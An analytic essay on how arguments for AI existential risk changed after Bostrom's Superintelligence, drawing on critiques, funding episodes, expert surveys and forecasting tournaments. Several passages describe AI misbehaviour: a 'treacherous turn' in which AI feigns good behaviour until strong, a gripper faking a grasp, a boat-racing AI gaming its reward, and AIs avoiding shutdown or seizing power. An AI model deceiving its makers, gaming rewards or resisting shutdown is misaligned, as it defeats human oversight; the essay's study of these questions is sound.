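By 2019, many people who worked on AI risk had moved away from the argument that first drew them in, which was made in most detail in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) compares that book with the reasons people gave later. Adamczewski did the work at FHI, Bostrom's institute.

The book argued that the danger came from AI whose goals don't match human values. It assumed that superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a sudden jump, and it concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

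Much of the argument depends on the jump. A jump could put one AI so far ahead of the others that nothing could stop it, and it would leave people no time to learn by trial and error. The AI could also behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once it was strong, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". With gradual progress, weaker systems would presumably turn on their makers too, but fail and give people a warning.

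| Argument | Danger comes from misaligned goals | Relies on a sudden jump | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Christiano and Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| People misuse AI | No | No | Rarely on that scale |
| AI makes war between great powers likelier | No | No | Rarely on that scale |
| Competition erodes human values | No | No | Rarely on that scale |

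Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace expected AIs with the wrong goals to spread through the economy until human values gradually lost their influence. Adamczewski found that the later arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones. One reader, who works on AI safety, noted that the later arguments were scattered over a few blog posts. The posts did not explain clearly why people couldn't fix misaligned AI while it was still weak, or why misuse and war were problems specific to AI rather than common to any important technology. The reader's answer to the first question was that a fault can be easy to see but hard to repair, and that people may keep using a faulty system that works well enough.

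Richard Ngo reached a similar conclusion after a conference on AGI in 2019. He had thought that the people there held versions of one idea, but he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. The narrowest was close to Bostrom's, and the broadest was that AI will have a very large impact, so it is worth finding out how to steer it. Although several arguments for a conclusion usually make it more likely, Ngo thought that a field keeping its conclusions while its reasons change is "a warning sign for motivated cognition". He also gave nuclear weapons as a counterexample. Before anyone had built one, people could have disagreed about whether to worry about deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and that disagreement would not have made the worry foolish.

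### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI risk because he read *Superintelligence* and found it convincing. By the time of *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he had become one of the book's most careful critics. He put the chance of a really large jump in AI capabilities below 10%, but called the number somewhat made up.

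He also objected to the argument that AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would give it a reason to. An airliner with 100 windows, each open or shut, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and only one has every window shut. Yet airliners fly with their windows shut, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Predicting what goals an AI will have requires looking at how people will build it.

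Garfinkel argued against the treacherous turn on the grounds that widespread deception would be hard to miss. If each of 100 deceptive systems independently had a 90% chance of going undetected, the chance that all of them would is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. He mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The calculation assumes independence, but systems built in the same way might all escape notice for the same reason.

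He compared his position to that of someone who finds a doubtful assumption and missing steps in the published proof of a theorem that may still be true. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold, and his growing concern about other dangers from AI did not make up for the drop. He no longer felt comfortable urging someone inclined to work on biological risks to switch to AI. But he still ranked AI well above most areas and thought society was spending far too little on it. The world had spent more on making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* than it ever had on long-term AI safety and governance.

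Howie Lempel, the interviewer, couldn't understand how he had missed these problems before. Garfinkel suggested that people who sensed a gap in the argument assumed that someone better informed had filled it, perhaps in a private Google document. People also saw that the arguments were widely accepted and inferred that someone must have vetted them heavily. Lempel called this "an information cascade type of thing". Similarly, one of Adamczewski's readers said he felt discouraged from commenting because private discussions might already have covered anything he could add.

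Lempel and Garfinkel describe something closer to naive herding than to a cascade, because people mistook acceptance for scrutiny. Their account also fits the fact that few people took notice when Robin Hanson, Grace and the writer Brian Tomasik published objections like Garfinkel's before he did. It deserves some weight because the two had no obvious reason to make their own community look bad. But apart from Lempel's admission about himself, it is a guess about what other people were thinking.

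### The persistence argument

These reviews suggest an argument that members' priorities never depended on the reasons they gave:

- The original reasons for giving AI risk priority became weaker.
- The priority did not fall.
- A priority that rests on particular reasons falls when those reasons become weaker.
- So the priority did not rest on the original reasons.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but each is open to challenge.

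Some defenders say that the reasons did not become much weaker and that only the emphasis changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the danger of AI that seeks power separately from the claim that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress. They describe three ways AI could gain power, of which only the first relies on rapid progress: it could be far more capable than people, it could exist in a very large number of copies, or people could hand over tasks such as controlling military drones.

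This reply is fair but incomplete. The jump had also explained why people would not notice the danger and correct it in time, so anyone who gives up the jump needs another explanation. Bales and colleagues offer competition between companies and governments, and AI that appears safe until people deploy it. Garfinkel's point about failed deceptions applies directly to the second explanation.

Ngo discussed the same question with an early advocate of AI safety. He suggested that newcomers might have joined because of the old arguments and then rejected them, that the original advocates might have changed their minds, or that readers might have misunderstood what the advocates were emphasising. The advocate answered that even a sound field would show some changes of the first two kinds. Ngo replied that he had found more of them than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments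 slightly, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Another reader of Adamczewski's article thought the field had expanded to include some people who were outside it in 2010 but already worried mainly about misuse. If so, the arguments changed partly because the field included different people.

AI risk did not fall as a priority for the average member, but it did for some prominent individuals. Garfinkel's estimate fell tenfold. Wiblin and Harris (2020) report in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* that MacAskill had lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction in the next century and that AI stood out a bit less to him as a pivotal technology. Members' ratings of AI risk rose over the next few years. After MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, one member complained that it understated the risk from misaligned AI, and worried that students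 who came in through the book would feel misled when they met the rest of the movement. Members were evidently not copying MacAskill on this point, although they could have been following Cotra, Yudkowsky or others who were more worried.

MacAskill's concern about AI fell and then rose again as AI advanced, as one would expect from someone weighing evidence. He has since told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and that AI is now "the really big thing to focus on".

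A priority need not fall when the reasons for it weaken, because it depends on how a risk ranks against others, not just on how probable it is. Suppose that in 2014 a member of the movement saw a 50% chance of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. She put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if there was a jump and 5% if progress was gradual, for a total of 22.5%. If Garfinkel then persuaded her that the chance of a jump was only 10%, her total would drop to 8.5% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%). She could still rank AI first if she put every other danger well below that. But gradual progress would now account for more than half of her estimate, up from a ninth, so her priority would depend mostly on the arguments that people had worked out least.

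Many members say that a modest probability was always enough. One of Adamczewski's readers had the impression that a large portion of those who cited a sudden jump thought it less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) defends a minimal version, in which it is enough that the stakes are high and nobody can confidently rule the danger out. A critic who restated its premises objected to the claim that superintelligent AI has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, arguing that it is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade.

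Not everyone who prioritized AI relied on this argument. Karnofsky, for one, gave AI such a high priority only because he thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Someone who needs only a 1% chance to justify a priority would keep it through almost any criticism, so keeping it is very little evidence of whether they listen to criticism.

The best reply is that new evidence replaced the old. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but steered in circles because it could collect more points that way. Another learned to gather shields as protection from monsters, then went on gathering them where there were no monsters. These experiments date from 2016 and 2022. They are much better evidence that AI can acquire goals its makers didn't intend than anything Bostrom could cite in 2014, but they don't show that such an AI would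 seize power.

People also worked out the later arguments more fully. Richard Ngo wrote a report that develops the case from first principles, and discussed it with Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, split the argument into premises and gave each a probability. He later put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, which is high but well short of the book's conclusion that catastrophe was the likely outcome. The lower estimate is some evidence that people were not just looking for new ways to defend a fixed conclusion.

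The timing of changes in support, however, is mild evidence that many members' views depended on something other than the published case. When Garfinkel gave his interview, much of the newer case consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year, and the fuller reports had yet to appear. If members had been following the arguments closely, support for AI risk should have dipped in the late 2010s. In the surveys, it stayed about level between 2017 and 2019 and rose later. Progress in AI may already have been making up for the weaker arguments, or most members may never have heard that the arguments had weakened.

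### The same conclusion about a different technology

The persistence argument is strongest against MIRI. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, Collier observes that in the 2000s Yudkowsky imagined AI that programmers would write by hand, and had little faith in neural networks. Companies now train neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody fully understands the result, but MIRI's conclusion has stayed the same.

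Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that superintelligence would be dangerous however people built it. Collier grants that this answer would be consistent, but points out that they also use the opacity of neural networks as evidence for their view. Yudkowsky had reached the same view about AI's values in 2006, when he assumed that people would design the systems deliberately. If a chatbot's frightening behavior counts as evidence that AI will have alien goals, then the success of methods that have mostly stopped such behavior should count, at least slightly, as evidence against it.

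*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that a rapid intelligence explosion was never essential to the argument, and that the AIs in the book's own story can't improve themselves much until late on. Collier conceded that her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the story makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from the systems before it.

Collier is worried about AI, and she describes a field in which most researchers have come to disagree with MIRI about how suddenly the danger will arrive. If they had simply copied Yudkowsky, they would probably have copied his belief in a sudden arrival too, since much of his argument rested on it. That they kept his concern but dropped much of his reasoning suggests they thought independently about how AI could go wrong. It is weaker evidence about why they thought the subject important, because most of them had chosen their careers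 before they began to disagree.

### From extinction to concentration of power

The reasons have changed again in the 2020s. Many longtermists who used to concentrate on human extinction now give as much attention to the danger that a few people will use AI to take power permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons and other problems. In a survey of only 16 people at a meeting on existential security, MacAskill found that AI-enabled concentration of power ranked first and misaligned AI second. He also estimated that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of power.

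One member who asked colleagues about the shift found that little had been written to explain it in terms of the very long-term future. The member could think of good reasons for it. AI has turned out to understand human wishes fairly well, which makes alignment look more promising. Progress has been fast but continuous, so ambitious people can see what is coming and plan to exploit it. The American government also seems less likely to restrain them. But the member also suspected less respectable causes, such as the wish to find common ground with people who don't care about the distant future, and admitted to partly "deferring to the 'general zeitgeist'" without fully understanding the reasoning behind it.

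This illustrates the persistence argument, because AI stays at the top while the danger people have in mind changes, and at least one thoughtful member isn't sure why. On the other hand, if alignment looks more promising than it did, people who respond to evidence should worry less about misaligned AI and relatively more about other things. The newer concern also dates back to at least 2022, when the Future Fund, a grantmaker discussed below, named loss of control and concentration of power as the two main problems. A reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that it assumes people can control superintelligent AI, which nobody has yet established.

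Academic philosophers have begun to examine the arguments on both sides. Bales and colleagues found little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, and advised readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that it is plausible, not that it is very probable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three popular objections as formal arguments in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, because critics had made their case mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and hardly ever in scholarly journals. One objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no evidence for some critics' claim that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation.

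It would help if the critics wrote their own papers. One of the people reconstructing their arguments works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The two sides now sometimes argue directly, as in the replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, where philosophers discuss whether people could deter an AI much more powerful than themselves. But Sempere's complaint that one side has had far more full-time advocates is still true of most of the period when members formed their views.

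### What bad news can show

Most of the news about AI since 2020 has favoured those who took it seriously early, but this can't show that their belief was sound all along. In the earlier example, a crowd adopted a medical treatment because Ann and Bob did. If someone publishes another favourable signal, everyone goes on adopting the treatment. In a second crowd, people have shared all their signals and found ten more favourable than unfavourable, so the odds in the treatment's favour are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. They go on adopting it too, so an observer who sees both crowds carry on learns nothing about how either reached its view.

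A cascade and a well-informed crowd respond differently to an unfavourable signal. The cascade can break at once, because there is a 47% chance that the next person also holds an unfavourable signal and rejects the treatment. In the well-informed crowd, the odds in favour of the treatment drop to about 2,050 to 1, so everyone continues to accept it.

Garfinkel's talk and interview were bad news of this kind. He was a well-informed insider, and 80,000 Hours, which had done much to promote the cause, published the interview on its podcast. Support did not collapse. Because cascades break easily, this is fairly good evidence against a purely rational cascade, though it would be stronger if progress in AI had not been pushing support up at the same time.

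The conclusion's survival does not rule out naive herding. After one more unfavourable signal, the fifth person in the earlier table of naive reports would still be more than 99% sure of a claim that is probably false. Only counterevidence strong enough to change a careful person's view substantially can distinguish a naive herd from a sound belief. Garfinkel's objections changed his own view substantially. Most members apparently changed theirs less, but some had never relied on a sudden jump, and others may not have agreed with him.

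### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder was the main funder of the Future Fund, which treated AI as one of its top priorities. The fund's whole team resigned. The movement lost one of its largest donors, and its leaders had misjudged someone they had praised and relied on.

This reflected badly on people but was not evidence about AI, so a member who had weighed the arguments had no reason to worry less about AI. A member who had instead trusted the movement's leaders should have trusted them somewhat less on other subjects, including AI. If money had been driving the belief, losing a major funder should have weakened it.

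Support for AI risk rose between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, despite the collapse of FTX in November 2022. This is some evidence against both deference and money as explanations, but it is weakened by the release of ChatGPT in the same month, which improved the leaders' reputation for foresight just as FTX damaged their reputation for judgement. Members who lost faith in the leaders may also have left the movement and so missed the later survey. If support had an 80% chance of holding up when members had mostly weighed the evidence themselves, and a 60% chance when they had mostly deferred, the outcome would favour independent weighing by only 4 to 3.

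Clarke's survey, taken a month before FTX collapsed, found that members relied on Cotra, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky for forecasts about AI, and none of the four ran FTX or the Future Fund. A member could reasonably decide that the movement's leaders were poor judges of a businessman and still trust Cotra on computing power. Open Philanthropy also remained as a funder, and anyone who wanted a job in AI safety still had a reason to agree with it. A better test would compare members who lost a lot of trust after November 2022 with members who lost little, and see whether their views on AI diverged.

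### Paying critics

Two months before the collapse, the Future Fund offered large sums to anyone who could change its views on AI. Beckstead, by then at the fund, wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that others had not examined enough, and that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow". He published his probabilities and how much they would have to change for an entry to earn a prize.

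| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize listed |

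Few organisations have said so precisely what would change their minds. Beckstead wrote that changes of this size would significantly alter the fund's thinking, so the fund, at least, did not think any modest probability was enough. The change required was not especially large. Moving from 15% to 7% means dividing the odds by about 2.3, which is the effect of one unfavourable signal that is right 70% of the time.

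The prize also gave critics a reason to study AI risk closely. Beckstead wanted to find out whether experts who dismissed the danger could, if paid, explain where believers had gone wrong. Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) publicized the offer to philosophers.

Believers still controlled much of the process. The fund did not promise to read every essay, and planned to rely partly on researchers it trusted to pick out those worth serious attention. As a check, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term questions, to award its own prizes if it thought the fund had missed a deserving entry. But the panel was to look at entries that readers had nominated or voted for, so it might not have seen an argument that the community disliked.

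The test was never completed. After the bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists essays from the contest, starting with Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", and includes one by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI will change the world without taking it over.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and did pay. It received 135 entries and gave six of them between $25,000 and $50,000 each (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), for a total of $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). One first prize went to an essay arguing that interest rates show no sign that investors expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no reason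 to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Another winner put the chance of AI deceiving its makers by default at less than 1%. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The winning essays leaned heavily toward scepticism, and some readers took this to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried. One was "really quite upset". Schukraft answered that the staff held varied views and that the entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges, so it was natural for the winning essays to be more sceptical than the judges were. Other readers asked which essays had changed anyone's mind, and by how much. Schukraft's answer gave no figures, and his announcement, unlike the Future Fund's offer, did not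 state the judges' probabilities before and after.

People with well-founded views and people who had stopped listening would both have reported little change. A judge who knew the subject well had probably met most of the objections already. If the best of the 135 entries were weaker than she had expected, she should have become slightly more worried about AI, as Karnofsky did when the critics of *Superintelligence* failed to persuade him. Paying for the best objections is still a good sign, because an organisation that wanted only agreement would probably not have spent $300,000 on them. To learn whether the essays could have changed the organisation's views, an outsider would need to know what the judges believed before they read them.

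## Whether outsiders moved too, and how the forecasts fared

If public evidence moved effective altruists toward AI risk, it should also have moved informed people outside the movement in the same direction at about the same time. AI researchers are the natural group to check, because they saw the advances in machine learning first and few of them had ties to effective altruism.

### What AI researchers thought

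The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who helped develop the later arguments for AI risk, leads the surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team writes to authors from leading AI conferences, pays those who answer, and tells them beforehand only that the subject is the future of AI progress. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people from six conferences and journals, up from two in earlier waves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the questions have stayed nearly identical, which makes the waves easier to compare.

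| Wave | Answers | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something similar | Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | About 70% |

In 2023, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A version of the question about people failing to control AI had a median of 10%. In 2016, researchers answered only a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example, and the median was also 5%.

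Researchers' estimates of the danger therefore stayed level for seven years, while the share who wanted AI safety research to get more priority than it had at the time rose from 49% to 69%. The change in opinion was larger than these figures suggest. The field grew between 2016 and 2022, so people who answered "more" in 2022 wanted an increase from a higher level.

This change is consistent with researchers and members responding to the same evidence, and it happened over roughly the same years as the rise in members' ratings of AI risk. But AI Impacts ran no survey between 2016 and 2022, so we can't tell from its figures whether the researchers changed their views before or after the members did. The field also attracted many new people in those years, and they may account for some of the change.

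Wanting more research on a danger is also a much weaker view than ranking it above every other problem. Shared evidence explains fairly well why effective altruists stopped regarding AI risk as eccentric, but less well why so many of them put it first. They and the researchers may differ partly because they use the same estimate differently. An effective altruist who accepted the researchers' 5% chance of extinction would have reason to rank AI near the top, since few other problems carry a comparable risk, whereas most researchers are not in the habit of ranking the world's problems.

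AI researchers' timelines shortened over a year of rapid progress, but their estimates of the danger did not change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 paper on the 2023 survey, reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both.

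### How much the 5% means

Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

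Refusals like his probably made little difference to the median. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that opinions might explain about a tenth of the refusals, a figure Grace considers too high. Suppose it is right, and all of those people, about 1,700, would have answered zero. If everyone else who didn't answer resembled those who did, the true median would be the current 45th-percentile answer, since (10,000 − 1,700)/(20,000 − 1,700) is about 0.45. AI Impacts reports that this answer is also 5%.

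Researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. As Grace points out, this shows that enthusiasts did not produce the result. But since people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, weighing arguments probably had little influence on that answer. Some may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

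The researchers also disagreed widely about when AI could take over all tasks or occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed their answers and found that the median researcher put the chance at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of researchers gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%, so the median shouldn't be read as a consensus.

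Researchers at University College London ran another survey, which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered, a response rate of 4%. When respondents described their worries in their own words, existential risk did not make the top ten, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named it as their greatest worry. This result is compatible with Grace's, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But the two surveys suggest that most AI researchers did not share effective altruists' priorities, even when they shared some of their concern.

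### The persuasion tournament

Many outsiders who answer surveys about AI risk will never have studied the case for taking it seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, wanted to know what would happen if outsiders did study it. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

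Participants began by forecasting alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, moved into mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to argue well and to listen.

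The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the specialists at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The tournament report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), called this failure to converge its most puzzling result, given the millions of words participants had exchanged.

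Closing the gap would take less evidence than its size suggests. Moving from 0.38% to 3% multiplies the odds by about eight, which takes only two or three of the signals in the earlier examples that are right 70% of the time. The superforecasters heard the specialists' best arguments for months and did not find even that much evidence in them. The specialists heard the superforecasters' objections and kept their estimates.

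This counts against the idea that any careful person who studies the arguments will become as worried as effective altruists are. It is some evidence against separate weighing and common evidence as full explanations, though superforecasters' habits may also contribute to the disagreement. People who forecast elections and wars learn to expect that dramatic things mostly don't happen, and this rule works well except for events without precedent.

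But the superforecasters ranked the dangers in the same order as the specialists. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war was 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A donor who accepted these estimates and cared only about preventing extinction could still put AI first, depending on how much the donor thought money could achieve. The tournament is therefore better evidence against members' confidence than against their ranking of existential risks. It has little bearing on whether preventing extinction should take priority over fighting malaria.

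Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the other participants were. Naive herding depends on this kind of error, but the finding only hints at herding, because most people with a strong opinion overestimate how many others share it, even if they formed the opinion alone.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller study of the disagreement, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 participants. The worried half, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical half, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100.

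The participants found few questions whose answers would help narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides' forecasts. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only one point. Neither side moved much toward the other during the study.

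The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics apparently accepted that AI could go badly wrong, but they expected the world to change slowly and people to have time to react.

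If the participants understood their own minds, a few years of news about AI should not change many people's estimates of the danger. That fits the researchers who shortened their timelines by 13 years but did not change their estimate of extinction risk. It is hard to reconcile with the view that public events alone moved members from malaria to AI. But members who already thought advanced AI would be dangerous only had to be persuaded that it was coming soon, and events could do that. Karnofsky's path was roughly like this.

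### Expert panels since 2025

The institute now runs a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important a technology AI will be by 2040. The scale had ten levels, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10.

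The same people answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved over nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Most people's forecasts changed little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

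These answers are about how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The superforecasters had moved toward expecting greater change, but they were also the most optimistic about it. A panel can therefore come to agree with effective altruists that AI is important without agreeing that it is dangerous.

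The panel also expected advanced AI later than leading effective altruists did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, at least 15 years later than 80,000 Hours staff expect AGI. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the panel's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

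Such questions can be misread. In the first round, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and others passed this on as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, which is a different claim. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the problem.

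Outsiders' concern has grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the wider alarm in September 2026 to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers, which are common evidence for people inside and outside effective altruism. But the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether AI that improves itself is possible, when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

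But almost all of this came after AI risk had become a joint top priority in effective altruism, so it can't explain why the members changed their minds.

### How independent the outsiders were

Several of these groups had ties to effective altruism. According to Karger et al., roughly four in ten of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The tournament's results don't show whether the specialists' higher estimates reflect knowledge, the movement's influence, or a tendency for people who worry about extinction to specialize in it.

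Funding overlaps too, since Open Philanthropy supported both the Forecasting Research Institute and many of the groups whose views the institute was testing. The results don't look like an attempt to please a funder, because the superforecasters' figure was far below most estimates within the movement. Grace denies that funders influence the AI Impacts surveys, and argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then bias the results in return for the funding.

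Newer work has similar overlaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, sits on the expert panel, so the panel's average doesn't purely reflect outsiders' views either.

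Some survey methods deliberately let participants influence each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This can correct careless mistakes, but the final figures are not 272 independent opinions. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. They counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so agreeing with these estimates does not imply agreeing about extinction.

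Joint statements show even less about each person's evidence. In 2023 many AI experts signed Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for giving the danger the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A signature is a yes-or-no choice, like Carol's decision to adopt the treatment, and people often know which respected colleagues have already signed. But the employees know the technology well and were asking for something that could hold back their own employers, so their signatures are more informative than those of people with nothing at stake.

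Shared reading is harder to measure. *Superintelligence* had reached many AI researchers by 2016, so anyone with a considered view on the question had probably met arguments from FHI or MIRI, directly or secondhand. Dietterich's complaint about the wording is partly about this influence, since people who accept the movement's way of posing a question may also absorb some of its answer.

The least connected outsiders were probably the ordinary conference authors, whose median estimate of extinction was 5%, and the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. Both figures are below the estimates of many prominent effective altruists, and the conference authors' median did not rise between 2016 and 2023. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before the speakers had begun. Outsiders closer to the subject worry more. The same was true among members of the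 movement, and the reason is equally unclear in both cases.

### How the forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. By 2025 an AI had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance.

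Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so the specialists weren't better forecasters in general. The superforecasters' advantage in method seems to have disappeared on the subjects they knew least about.

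Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about the pace, but anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

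| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
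| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

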